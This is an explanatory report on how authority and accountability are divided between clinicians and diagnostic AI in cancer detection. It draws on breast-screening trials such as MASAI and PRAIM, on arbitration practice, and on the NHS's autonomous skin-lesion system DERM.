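# Authority and accountability between clinicians and diagnostic AI in cancer detection

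## What does a diagnostic AI do, and what counts as a missed cancer?

Diagnostic AI is software that assesses whether a medical image shows disease. In cancer detection, these images include mammograms (X-rays of the breast), CT scans, photographs of skin and microscope slides of tissue. Developers train the software on past images with known outcomes, and hospitals and screening programmes use it alongside clinicians who interpret the same images. This raises questions about who may decide what happens to the patient and who is accountable when a cancer goes undetected.

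Most of the evidence comes from breast screening. Many programmes outside the United States use double reading, in which two readers judge each woman's images and a set procedure settles any disagreement, so rules for conflicting opinions existed before any AI took part. A reader can be a radiologist, a specially trained radiographer or an AI. England is now testing AI readers in the EDITH trial. According to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*, the trial has begun recruiting in Cambridge and should include nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites over three years.

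### From X-ray to result

The NHS in England invites a woman of 58 for breast screening every three years. A mammographer takes two images of each breast and notes any symptom the woman mentions. *Breast screening: guidance for image reading* (2024) sets out the next steps. The first reader views the images on a pair of high-resolution monitors, alongside the woman's earlier mammograms if the service holds them, and records either a normal result or an opinion that she needs further tests. A second reader must do the same, but each service chooses whether the second reader can see the first reader's opinion.

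If both readers find nothing, the woman returns to routine screening and should have her result within two weeks of the appointment. If they disagree, the case is discordant and usually goes to arbitration, where a third reader or a small panel looks again and makes the final decision. Some services also arbitrate cases that both readers have flagged, to lower a high recall rate. Recall means calling the woman back to an assessment clinic for further tests. Most women who are recalled do not have cancer.

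The systematic review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026) sets out three broad ways AI can enter this sequence. It can replace the second reader. It can sort the cases first, so that its score determines how many humans look at each one. Or it can mark suspicious areas and leave every decision to the humans. Sweden's MASAI trial used AI for sorting. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the software scored mammograms from 1 to 10, one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

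The EDITH trial is testing AI at two points in the reading process. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) tells women that in one group the AI looks for cancers after an NHS expert has read the images, and that in another it rates the likelihood of cancer beforehand. In both groups, a human expert reads every image and the usual human arbitration settles the outcome, according to the trial's entry in ISRCTN, a registry of clinical studies.

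### How a score becomes a flag

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's mammography system, which researchers have tested on NHS images. One part of the system uses all four images to make a prediction for the whole case. Another draws boxes around suspicious areas in each image. Another part combines these results to give each box a score, and the highest becomes the woman's score. Human readers see the boxes that score above a cut-off, but not the scores. They can also compare the images with her earlier mammograms, which the system does not analyse.

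People choose the operating point, the cut-off score above which the AI's output counts as a flag. A lower operating point catches more cancers but also flags more healthy women. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of the Google system at two London services in silent mode, that is, on live cases but with no influence on care. At the first operating point, which the team set from older data, the AI flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers wanted to recall 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the team moved to a stricter operating point, and the AI flagged 6.7% and 10% over the remaining weeks. The mix of women also changed from week to week, so the operating point may not explain the whole drop.

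"The AI missed it" can mean that the model gave the images a low score, or that it gave them a fairly high score just below the threshold someone had set.

### Counting hits and misses

Two kinds of cancer are found after a negative screen. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose before the next screen is due, often because the woman has noticed a symptom. A next-round cancer is one found at the next screen. The table covers 10,000 hypothetical women up to and including that next screen.

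| | Recalled | Not recalled | All women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at this screen | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Interval cancer | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Next-round cancer | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| No cancer found by the next round | 310 | 9,500 | 9,810 |
| All women | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

The first two rows match the English rates in *Breast screening: reporting, classification and monitoring of interval cancers* (2024), which are about 9 screen-detected and 3 interval cancers for every 1,000 women screened. The table simplifies by not showing that some interval cancers appear in women whom the programme recalled and then cleared. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, found 59 such cancers among 911 interval cancers in Norway.

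Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of recalled women who turn out to have cancer, here 90 of 400, or 22.5%. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the readers do not recall, here 9,500 of 9,810, or 96.8%.

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer who are flagged, so the same readings can give different figures depending on which cancers are counted. Counting only the cancers found at this screen almost guarantees a perfect score, here 90 out of 90. Adding the interval cancers lowers sensitivity to 90 out of 120, or 75%, and adding the next-round cancers as well lowers it to 90 out of 190, or 47%.

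Published sensitivity figures also depend on which cancers are counted. Kelly and colleagues report a sensitivity of 91.3% for the Google system on screen-detected cancers alone, and 54.1% when interval and next-round cancers are included. The first human readers reached 43.7% on that longer count. A hospital comparing one product's 91% with another's 54% could therefore be looking at equally good software. The longer count does not measure avoidable error, because a tumour found three years later may have been invisible or absent when the first reader looked.

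### Why a miss comes to light late

Nobody biopsies the 9,600 women who were not recalled, so the programme learns of a missed cancer only when symptoms appear or at the next screen, two years later in Norway and three in England. This is why Warren and colleagues needed 39 months of records. The EDITH researchers plan to follow women for a further four years. The MASAI researchers had published early results by 2023, but their main result on interval cancers appeared only in January 2026. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. A service that starts using an AI can see within weeks whether it is recalling more women, but needs years to learn whether it is missing more cancers.

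A late diagnosis does not always mean that somebody overlooked something. According to the interval-cancer guidance in England, about 80% of interval cancers were not visible on the previous mammogram. Another 13% showed changes so subtle that most readers would not have detected them, and most readers would have detected the remaining 7%. At those rates, the 30 interval cancers in the table would split into roughly 24, 4 and 2.

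Other reviewers have reached different proportions. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, reviewers judged that 60.6% of 429 interval cancers were truly negative at screening, 26.3% showed minimal signs and 13.1% were false negatives, meaning cancers that the readers should have picked up. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (2026), radiologists reviewed only 46 interval cancers, from a form of mammography that images the breast in layers, and classed 41% as truly negative and 17% as false negatives. Differences in method may explain part of the gap. Someone who knows where the tumour later appeared can find a faint shadow there more easily, which is why English reviewers must first examine the old images without seeing the ones taken at diagnosis.

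AI has made it harder to say whether a cancer was visible at screening. Of the 429 interval cancers, 143 had received the software's top score at screening, and in 47 of those the human reviewers still saw nothing on the earlier images. The Norwegian review *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?* found that 37 of 120 interval cancers with the top score had a mark in the correct place, although reviewers had classed the images as truly negative. That suggests the software can pick up something that people cannot, but the evidence is weakened because most marks on the least visible cancers were correct in only one of the two views of the breast. Warren and colleagues found a larger problem with the Google system, which flagged 27% of the women who went on to have interval cancers but marked the cancer itself in only 16%. A study that scores whole cases would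 count every flagged cancer as detected, including those where the AI's box pointed a clinician to healthy tissue.

### Four combinations of human and AI reading

Suppose a woman has cancer that nobody knows about yet, and one human and one AI read her images.

If both flag her, she will normally go on to the assessment clinic, although a service that arbitrates such cases can still send her home. In Norway, where two radiologists read the images, both flagged 2,327 of the 3,024 screen-detected cancers. One radiologist had scored the images as negative in the other 697 (23%), so disagreement over a real cancer was common even without AI.

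Sometimes only the human reader flags a woman who has cancer. The Google system did not flag about 9% of the cancers that screening found. If the woman is recalled anyway, the AI's error does her no harm. If she is not, the people who made the final decision have to explain why they gave the software's negative result more weight than a trained colleague's suspicion, and whether they knew how often the software missed cancers of this kind.

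When only the AI flags a woman and the clinicians send her home, the record shows that there was a warning and that somebody decided against it. Whether that person had good reason to overrule the AI depends on what was on the screen at the time. The flag was then one of many, and most of the others were false, even if this one seems plainly right in hindsight. Of the 8,732 arbitrations in the study by Warren and colleagues, with and without AI, 8,148 concerned women who had no cancer. The AI may also have drawn its box in the wrong place on the image.

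Most interval cancers belong to the remaining group, in which neither reader flags the woman. Both radiologists had scored the images as negative in 735 of the 911 Norwegian cases, and Kelly and colleagues found that the AI left three-quarters of interval cancers unflagged. Often the cancer was not visible on the images. When it was, the AI's presence may have weakened the human check. A reader who sees no mark may look less carefully, a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Where AI sorts the cases, a low score may also have removed the second human reader. Whoever approved the workflow made that choice, and the radiologist on duty may have had no say in it.

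### Authority, responsibility, accountability and liability

In ordinary speech "who is responsible?" can mean any of four things. They often fall on different people.

Authority is permission to decide, and in screening it comes from the programme's rules. Trainee readers in England can enter an opinion on a case, but the national software does not count it towards the result. Only qualified clinicians could arbitrate until Public Health England opened the role to consultant radiographers, as the Society of Radiographers reported. An AI's authority also depends on rules. LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI* quotes the researcher Sian Taylor-Phillips as saying that the rule for EDITH is that "all clinical decisions" stay with NHS staff.

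Responsibility is about who must do what. An English mammography reader must report at least 5,000 cases a year, decide whether to request earlier images held elsewhere, and judge whether a symptom matters. Adding an AI to the pathway creates new tasks to assign, such as choosing the operating point and monitoring the recall rate.

Accountability is the duty to explain what happened and put it right, and someone who never saw the image can be accountable. When one English service reads mammograms for another, *Implementing remote image reading in the NHS Breast Screening Programme* (2025) makes the directors of screening at both services accountable for organising the work. If a later review finds that a cancer was obvious on the old mammogram, the service must tell the woman under the duty of candour, a legal duty to be open with patients when care has gone wrong.

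Legal liability concerns who must pay damages. A service can owe a patient an explanation without owing her damages. The standard of care is the conduct the law expects of a reasonable clinician in the circumstances. In a negligence claim against a clinician, a court will generally ask whether the care fell below that standard and whether that failure caused harm.

Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, divides the subject by institution instead, into legal liability, professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight. Agyei uses the term "accountability vacuum" for cases where nobody has clearly assigned the work of validating, monitoring and correcting a clinical AI, or where the assignment exists only on paper. The law may well still apply in these cases.

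An arbitrator might dismiss an AI-only flag on a woman whose cancer appears 14 months later. The arbitrator has the authority to dismiss the flag and the responsibility to examine the images properly first. The director of screening may have to account for a workflow that sent the arbitrator so many false flags, and the hospital or the manufacturer may face a claim. The AI can share the authority, as it did in MASAI, where its score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. It cannot explain the decision to the patient or compensate her, so a programme that gives decisions to software still needs a person or an organisation to do both.

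## Which decisions are given to the AI, and which stay with the clinician?

The two decisions that matter most to a woman in screening are to recall her and to dismiss her case until the next invitation. In ordinary double reading, nobody makes either decision alone. Adding an AI changes who can make them, and it can also change whether clinicians form their own opinion before they see the software's.

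### From marks on an image to discharge

The arrangements below run in roughly rising order of AI authority.

In its most limited role, the AI marks suspicious areas on the image. The reader sees the marks while reading and can ignore them. The software cannot recall a patient or close a case, and in a double-reading programme two people must still agree that a mammogram is normal. But their opinions may be less independent because both saw the same marks.

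A safety net delays the AI's influence on the radiologist. Germany's PRAIM study, reported by Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), used one. The radiologist first reads the images without AI marks. If the radiologist finds nothing but the AI's score is very high, an alert outlines the suspicious area, and the radiologist must accept or reject the alert. No alert appears if the radiologist has already judged the images suspicious.

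An AI used as an extra reader has more power because its flag can make people look again. Two humans read each case as usual, and if both find nothing but the AI flags the woman, her case goes to arbitration. The AI cannot recall her or cancel a human's flag. Eisemann and colleagues cite an earlier study in which this design found additional cancers, most of them aggressive.

When the AI replaces the second reader, its reading counts as one of the two. If the human and the AI both find nothing, the case closes and no second person sees the images. If they differ, arbitration decides the case, and this is usually when clinicians learn what the AI flagged. According to Eisemann and colleagues' summary of Sweden's ScreenTrustCAD study, one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women.

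In triage, the AI's score determines how many radiologists read each woman's exam. A low-scoring exam goes to one radiologist, who can clear it alone. A high-scoring exam goes to two, but the score does not force arbitration, as a flag would if the AI were replacing one of the readers. If both radiologists find nothing, the woman is not recalled.

Programmes could also let the AI clear low-risk cases without a human reading them, while humans read the rest. In a hybrid version, the AI would also recall women on its own when its score is high enough.

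The last arrangement is discharge with no clinician, which some NHS skin cancer services already use. Unlike the cases removed from screening, these patients have a lesion that a GP has already found suspicious, so a negative AI result overrides a doctor's concern.

In the table, "alone" means without the agreement of another reader, human or AI. In the breast screening rows, the starting point is double reading with arbitration.

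| Arrangement | Who can recall alone? | Who can dismiss alone? | When do clinicians see the AI's opinion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks on the image | Nobody | Nobody | While reading |
| Safety net | Nobody | Nobody | After finding nothing |
| Extra reader | Nobody | Nobody | Usually at arbitration |
| Replacement for the second reader | Nobody | Nobody, but the AI's agreement is enough | Usually at arbitration |
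| Triage to one or two readers | One radiologist if the score is low, unless the programme requires a discussion | One radiologist if the score is low | While reading, if the software also marks the images |
| Removal of low-risk cases | Nobody | The AI | Never, for the removed cases |
| Hybrid reading | The AI, if its confidence is high | The AI, if its confidence is high | Not before the AI's decision |
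| Discharge with no clinician | Does not apply: a dermatologist decides on further tests | The AI | At the dermatologist's review, for flagged cases only |

### MASAI

Triage has the best evidence, because the MASAI researchers tested it in a randomised trial at four Swedish sites. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading, and excluded 19 of them from the analysis (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*).

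In the AI group of the MASAI trial, only examinations that the software gave the top score went to a second radiologist. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, but humans made every recall decision. Because the trial tested triage and marking together, its results cannot show how much each contributed.

The counts below come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), and the rates from Gommers and colleagues.

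| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In an earlier analysis of the trial, AI cut the radiologists' screen-reading workload by 44%, to a little over one reading per woman instead of two.

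MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, meaning it tested whether the new method was worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance, here 20%. The interval cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the control group's rate (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit is below 1.20, so the AI-supported method met the non-inferiority criterion.

The range also includes 1, so the result is compatible with fewer interval cancers, the same number, or up to 18% more. An 18% increase would mean about three extra interval cancers for every 10,000 women screened. AusDoc's headline that AI cuts interval cancers by 12% therefore presents the trial's best estimate as an established effect. The non-inferiority result also does not show that the software could read mammograms without a radiologist, because MASAI compared two radiologists with one or two radiologists using AI. Gommers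 told ecancer that the study does not support replacing healthcare professionals.

The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger (p = 0.031). Sensitivity was higher with AI across age groups and breast densities, and for invasive cancers but not in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. In women with extremely dense breasts, whose tumours are harder to see on a mammogram, sensitivity was 71.1% with AI and 60% without, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

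These sensitivity figures include screen-detected and interval cancers but not those found at the next round. This omission matters because the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the remaining extra cancers would probably have been found at the next round. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them was overdiagnosis. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, has called for further studies of these women's later screening rounds.

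The trial was also limited to one AI system, one type of mammography device and one country, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. Experience matters more under triage than under double reading, because most women depend on a single person's judgement. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have nevertheless already begun to introduce AI-supported screening.

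### PRAIM

PRAIM was larger than MASAI but not randomised. Eisemann and colleagues analysed 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The 119 radiologists could choose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer. If at least one of a woman's two radiologists used it, she counted in the AI group.

The software used one model, tuned for high sensitivity, to tag examinations as normal in the radiologist's worklist, and another, tuned for high specificity, to trigger the safety net. The developers set the cut-offs on older German data so that about 60% of examinations would get the normal tag and 1.5% would trigger the safety net. The software gave no assessment of the remaining examinations.

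The safety net triggered for 3,959 of the 260,739 women in the AI group. Radiologists saw the alert in 2,233 of these cases, because it stays hidden when the reader has already found the images suspicious. They accepted 1,077 alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the other radiologist might have caught some of them.

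Radiologists also rejected 1,156 alerts, slightly more than half of those they saw. Nobody yet knows how many of the women with rejected alerts had cancer, so it is unclear how many rejections were correct. The researchers planned to follow these women for two to three years to find out.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists in the AI group found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The adjusted recall rates were 37.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group. Part of the increase came from ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of breast cancer confined to the milk ducts, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Some of those cancers would never have become invasive, so overdiagnosis is a concern here too.

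The adjustment matters because some radiologists preferred the AI viewer for examinations tagged normal and an ordinary viewer for the others, which left more cancers in the control group. The researchers reweighted the groups to match on who had read the images and what the AI had predicted. Before reweighting, the AI group had 6.4 cancers per 1,000 and the control group 6.0. Recalls were also higher with AI, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4. The finding that AI did not increase recalls therefore depends on the statistical model.

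Several checks support the model. In one, the researchers replaced the AI with a sham intervention that should have had no effect, and the difference in detection shrank to 0.8%. The confidence interval was wide (−9.9% to 11.6%), so a moderate bias remains possible. Three of the authors work for Vara, the company that makes the software. MASAI is smaller but provides stronger evidence, because its random assignment avoids the problem of radiologists choosing their cases.

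Even when the radiologist makes the decision, the AI's tag may influence it. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 30 seconds on those with no AI tag. Easy images take less time anyway, so the tag may not explain the whole gap. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that normal tags may reduce unnecessary recalls through automation bias. The same bias could lead a radiologist to miss a cancer in an examination that the AI had tagged as normal.

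### Letting the AI decide only when its confidence is high

PRAIM's three-way split is a form of deferral by confidence. The AI classifies cases with very low or very high scores and leaves the uncertain cases in between to radiologists. In PRAIM, radiologists still read every case, but the same split could determine which cases they never see.

Eisemann and colleagues simulated accepting every normal tag as the examination's final result. The number of readings would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15.0%, while the adjusted detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than the control group's.

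Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among the examinations tagged normal, and automatic dismissal would have missed all of them. The radiologists recalled 1,905 women to find these cancers, or about 95 for each cancer. Before letting the software dismiss anyone, a programme would have to decide whether sparing the other 1,885 women a recall justifies delaying 20 diagnoses, which is a question of values as well as accuracy. The simulation assumes that radiologists would read the remaining images as they did in the study, but a worklist with fewer normal cases might change how they work.

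Sarah Verboom and colleagues in the Netherlands went further by testing a hybrid that would let the AI recall women as well as dismiss them. Allegretto's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes the study, which used 41,469 past mammograms from 15,522 women in the Dutch screening programme. The researchers divided the women into two equal groups, chose the cut-offs on one and tested them on the other. The AI decided whether to recall a woman only when its prediction counted as certain, and two radiologists read the remaining cases.

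The best measure of uncertainty was the entropy of the average probability of cancer in the most suspicious region. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, entropy is H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). It is close to zero when p is near 0 or 1 and highest when p is 0.5. A confident prediction, meaning one with low entropy, can therefore be either "almost certainly cancer" or "almost certainly not".

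Under this rule, radiologists would have read 61.9% of the examinations, reducing their workload by 38%. The recall rate would have been 23.6 per 1,000, compared with 23.9 under standard double reading, and the cancer detection rate would have been the same, at 6.6 per 1,000. (Allegretto gives these rates as percentages, but they fit the study's cancer numbers only as rates per 1,000.) The AI was also more accurate when its predictions were classed as certain. The area under the curve, which measures how well scores separate cancers from other cases (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), was 0.96 for certain predictions and 0.87 for uncertain ones.

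One screen-detected cancer would have been missed, a ductal carcinoma in situ in a 52-year-old woman. The first radiologist had scored the breast as normal, the second found it suspicious, and arbitration led to her recall. The AI gave her a score of 30 with an uncertainty of 0.57, which counted as "certain" only because it was below the cut-off the researchers had chosen.

Verboom told Allegretto that radiologists also made more mistakes on the examinations where the AI was uncertain. Deferral therefore gives radiologists the cases on which they are least reliable, and they would need enough time to read them. The study used old images, so the AI's decisions did not affect any woman's care. Verboom's team plans to test the approach on new patients.

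Rules as well as limited evidence hinder the use of such designs in breast screening. Germany's programme follows a binding national guideline under which two radiologists read each mammogram independently, so an AI's "normal" tag cannot replace either of them. In the United States, regulations under the federal Mammography Quality Standards Act require the report to name the physician who interpreted the mammogram, so software cannot be the only reader.

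### DERM and discharge without a clinician

In parts of the NHS, an AI system can already discharge a patient with suspected skin cancer. The system is DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), made by the British company Skin Analytics. *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), describes its use. NICE advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use.

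A GP refers the patient urgently for suspected skin cancer, and a healthcare worker photographs the lesion through a magnifying lens attached to a smartphone. The AI, DERM, then assigns the image to one of seven categories, from melanoma to benign, and picks the most serious if the lesion has features of more than one. If the result is benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway without a clinician reviewing the decision, and gets advice on when to seek help again. If the result is cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist reviews the case remotely and decides what to do next. DERM cannot order a biopsy or start treatment.

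About a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway are not suitable for DERM, including those covered by hair, under nails, or on the palms and soles. Patients with these lesions need another form of assessment.

#### Permission to work alone

The skin AI DERM has a Class III CE mark, the European Union's highest class for medical devices. According to *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection*, the NHS can use skin AI without a clinician's review if the software has this certification or a Class IIa mark under the UK's own system. The hospital still has to decide whether to use it this way.

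NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* notes that NICE's committee at first recommended only further research. In May 2025 NICE instead recommended DERM conditionally for three years while the company gathers more evidence. A healthcare professional must review results for people with black or brown skin, because most of the accuracy data come from white patients. In one of the main studies nobody had black skin, and in another only 1% did. Services must also monitor DERM's accuracy and add safeguards, such as a clinician's review, when necessary.

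NHS England asks for informed consent before DERM analyses a patient's images. It also advises a new site to consider having a clinician check the results at first, and to move to autonomous use once there is "local confidence in implementation practices". Each site therefore decides when it is ready, with no fixed number of cases or maximum error rate to meet.

Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* describes DERM in broader terms, as "authorised to independently make clinical decisions on skin cancer without oversight". It adds that NICE's risk measures are guidance, so hospitals can consider them locally. When DERM would discharge a patient with black or brown skin, the company's platform can automatically send the case to a clinician instead. The company says this typically affects 2% to 4% of patients.

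#### How many cancers it misses

In the company's NHS data from April 2020 to November 2023, DERM's sensitivity was 97% for skin cancer overall and 95% for melanoma. The data covered 85,955 lesions, but only 27,747 had been assessed by a recent version of DERM and had the final outcomes needed to calculate sensitivity.

Two studies compared the sensitivity of DERM with that of dermatologists. In one, DERM reached 94.0% and dermatologists viewing images remotely reached 97.0%. In the other, DERM reached 96.0% and dermatologists seeing patients in person reached 93.8%. The confidence intervals overlapped in both studies, and neither tested whether the methods were equivalent. NICE found no evidence that DERM was less sensitive than dermatologists, which is a weaker claim than saying it was shown to be as sensitive.

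Skin Analytics (2026) uses another measure in its marketing, stating that DERM "correctly rules out skin cancer 99.5% of the time". That figure can be true even if the software misses 3% of cancers. Suppose DERM assesses 10,000 people, of whom 6% have skin cancer, the share NICE gives for urgent referrals. Clearing everyone would be right 94% of the time. With 97% sensitivity, DERM would miss 18 of the 600 cancers. If it also cleared 42% of the 9,400 people without cancer, as the company's economic model assumes, it would correctly clear 3,948. About 99.5% of its negative results would then be right, but those 18 people with cancer would have left the urgent pathway.

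A clinician's review would catch some of those 18. NICE's external assessors estimated that adding this review could raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. But it takes up much of the time DERM is meant to save. At two NHS trusts, reviewers overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges DERM proposed. Since DERM's sensitivity there was at least 96%, most of the patients the reviewers kept on the pathway probably did not have cancer. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (2023), which studied those trusts, concluded that services could safely drop the review for low-risk lesions.

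In a commentary on that study, Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) raised concerns about its data, including attrition bias, which arises when patients with incomplete outcomes drop out of the analysis. For example, a patient still waiting for a biopsy result could have appeared as benign. The *Response* accepted the point about attrition in part but said it did not substantially undermine the results. It also said that DERM had continued to meet its sensitivity targets of at least 95% for melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma and 90% for less dangerous lesions. Skin Analytics had collected the data itself as part of its routine monitoring.

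#### Dermatologists' objections

When NICE issued its recommendation in 2025, the British Association of Dermatologists said that AI could transform dermatology services. The Independent's *New AI tool to spot skin cancer to be used in NHS* reported that the association still wanted all patients to have some input from a dermatologist until there was more real-world evidence.

Clinical experts advising NICE pointed out that a dermatologist who sees the patient can examine the rest of the skin and find a lesion that nobody photographed, although they accepted that staff shortages made full-body checks impractical. They were also concerned that DERM recognises only a limited range of benign conditions. A patient with an inflammatory skin disease might therefore leave the urgent pathway without a diagnosis and join the routine waiting list, whereas a dermatologist could have diagnosed and treated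 it at the first appointment. If this happened to many patients, DERM would save dermatologists less time than its discharge rate suggests.

#### The position in 2026

NICE reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left its recommendations unchanged. However, the updated *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* moved a comparison of DERM's accuracy with that of remote dermatologists from essential to supporting evidence. Data on workload and on accuracy in people with black or brown skin remain essential. NICE could therefore recommend DERM for routine use without a new study directly comparing how many cancers DERM and remote dermatologists miss.

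The most recent results come from two hospitals that used a Class III skin AI, which, according to Skin Analytics, can only be DERM. HealthDay's *EADV* (2026) reports that 8,391 patients went through the autonomous pathway and that 86% consented to an autonomous decision. The AI selected 37% of cases for discharge at one hospital and 32% at the other, but exclusions reduced the actual rates to 31% and 25%. Biopsy rates were lower than in conventional face-to-face care. HealthDay describes false negatives as "rare" without giving a number. It says the researchers found no adverse outcomes in the follow-up available, but as in breast screening, a missed cancer may take time to appear.

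Use of DERM is expanding before NICE's three-year evidence period ends. *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, October 2026) reported that the system was going live across 18 NHS trusts in the South East of England. Skin Analytics says 25 trusts were already using it and expects the rollout to cover a further 9 million people. The company's modelling suggests that up to a third of urgent referrals in the region could end in discharge before a first outpatient appointment.

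Skin Analytics has also announced DERM Zero, a version that works with an ordinary smartphone, without a magnifying lens. According to the company's announcement (2026), pharmacies and GP surgeries could use it to give patients an autonomous result. NICE's recommendation covers only hospital-based services that assess images after a GP's referral.

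## What happens when the AI and a human reader disagree?

A patient whom DERM discharges gets no second opinion. In breast screening, human arbitrators settle disagreements between the AI and a human reader, so a woman gains nothing from the software if they dismiss a cancer it marked.

### How arbitration works

Each English service sets its own triggers for arbitration. Under the image-reading guidance, *Breast screening*, these can include the readers' opinions and a symptom the woman reported at her appointment.

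An arbitrator who decides alone or leads a panel should also work in the assessment clinic, where clinicians learn which suspicious findings turn out to be cancer. The director of screening approves each arbitrator and reviews their results every year. Practice still differs between services, according to two national surveys covering 49 units (Hackney, Szczepura and colleagues, 2021, *Breast screening reporting and arbitration*).

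The arbitrators look at the new mammograms and any earlier ones that the service holds. They can also see the first two readers' opinions, including any notes and any diagrams marking the suspicious area. An AI reader provides less information. The Google system's boxes, for example, come without any description of what it has found.

The service records the final outcome in the national software. A reader who wants to recall a woman must enter a reason, but the guidance does not require one when arbitrators decide not to recall her. Unless local rules require more, the record may therefore show that arbitrators dismissed an AI flag, but not why.

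The main purpose of arbitration is to spare healthy women a recall. In a UK study of 805,206 women, reported by Diagnostic Imaging, one or both human readers wanted to recall 6.19%, and arbitration reduced this to 4.08%. Public Health England's *Guidance on who can undertake arbitration* (2016) stated that an arbitrator "cannot increase the sensitivity of the screen reading", and the current guidance repeats the point. Arbitrators mostly see women whom a reader has already flagged, so they can recall or wrongly clear those who have cancer, but they rarely find additional cancers. An AI that flags different women gives arbitrators more cancers that they could either recall or miss.

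### Reviewing only disagreements, or every proposed recall

An AI reader's power depends on whether the service arbitrates only discordant cases or every proposed recall.

Some screening services send a case to arbitration only when the two readers disagree. If a human and an AI both flag a woman at one of these services, she is recalled and nobody checks the decision. Other services send every proposed recall to arbitration, so her case would be reviewed again first. A negative AI result also matters more at services that arbitrate only disagreements. A woman whom two human readers would both have flagged would have gone straight to the clinic. If an AI replaces one of those readers and does not flag her, her case goes to arbitration instead, and the arbitrators may decide not to recall her.

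Readers may also flag more women when they know that colleagues will check every proposed recall, rather than only disagreements. Warren and colleagues compared two London centres, one using each rule. Before arbitration, the human readers' combined specificity was 93.6% at the centre that reviewed only disagreements and 88.8% at the centre that reviewed every proposed recall. After arbitration, the figures were 96.4% and 96.6%.

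### What 22 readers did with the AI's flags

The same study shows in the most detail how people arbitrate between a colleague and an AI. Warren and colleagues took the records of 50,000 women, 25,000 from each centre, most of them screened in 2016. They excluded 4,354 women whose images the AI could not process, such as those with implants, and 44 with inadequate records, leaving 45,602.

Each woman's mammograms went through two versions of double reading. The human arm used the opinions of her two original readers. The AI arm kept the first reader's opinion and replaced the second with the Google system's. Whenever the centre's own rules called for arbitration, a pair of readers made a fresh decision. Working in changing pairs, 22 radiologists and consultant radiographers arbitrated 8,732 cases.

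Each pair first viewed the current mammograms and any from the previous round. They then saw the paperwork with the original readers' opinions or, in the AI arm, the first reader's opinion together with the AI's boxes. They scored each breast from 1 to 5, where 3 or more meant recall, and drew a box around any area they wanted the clinic to examine. They also recorded whether the earlier images had changed their decision and whether they were satisfied with the AI's assessment.

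Only one of the 22 had used AI before. The company trained them with a ten-minute video and 100 example cases. The pairs knew which cases involved the AI, as they would in a real clinic, but they also knew their decisions would not affect anyone's care.

The table shows the results for both centres together. Before arbitration, a flag from either reader counts as a recall.

| | Human arm, before | Human arm, after | AI arm, before | AI arm, after |
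|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: screen-detected cancers (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Sensitivity: interval cancers (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Sensitivity: next-round cancers (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Sensitivity: all cancers (723) | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

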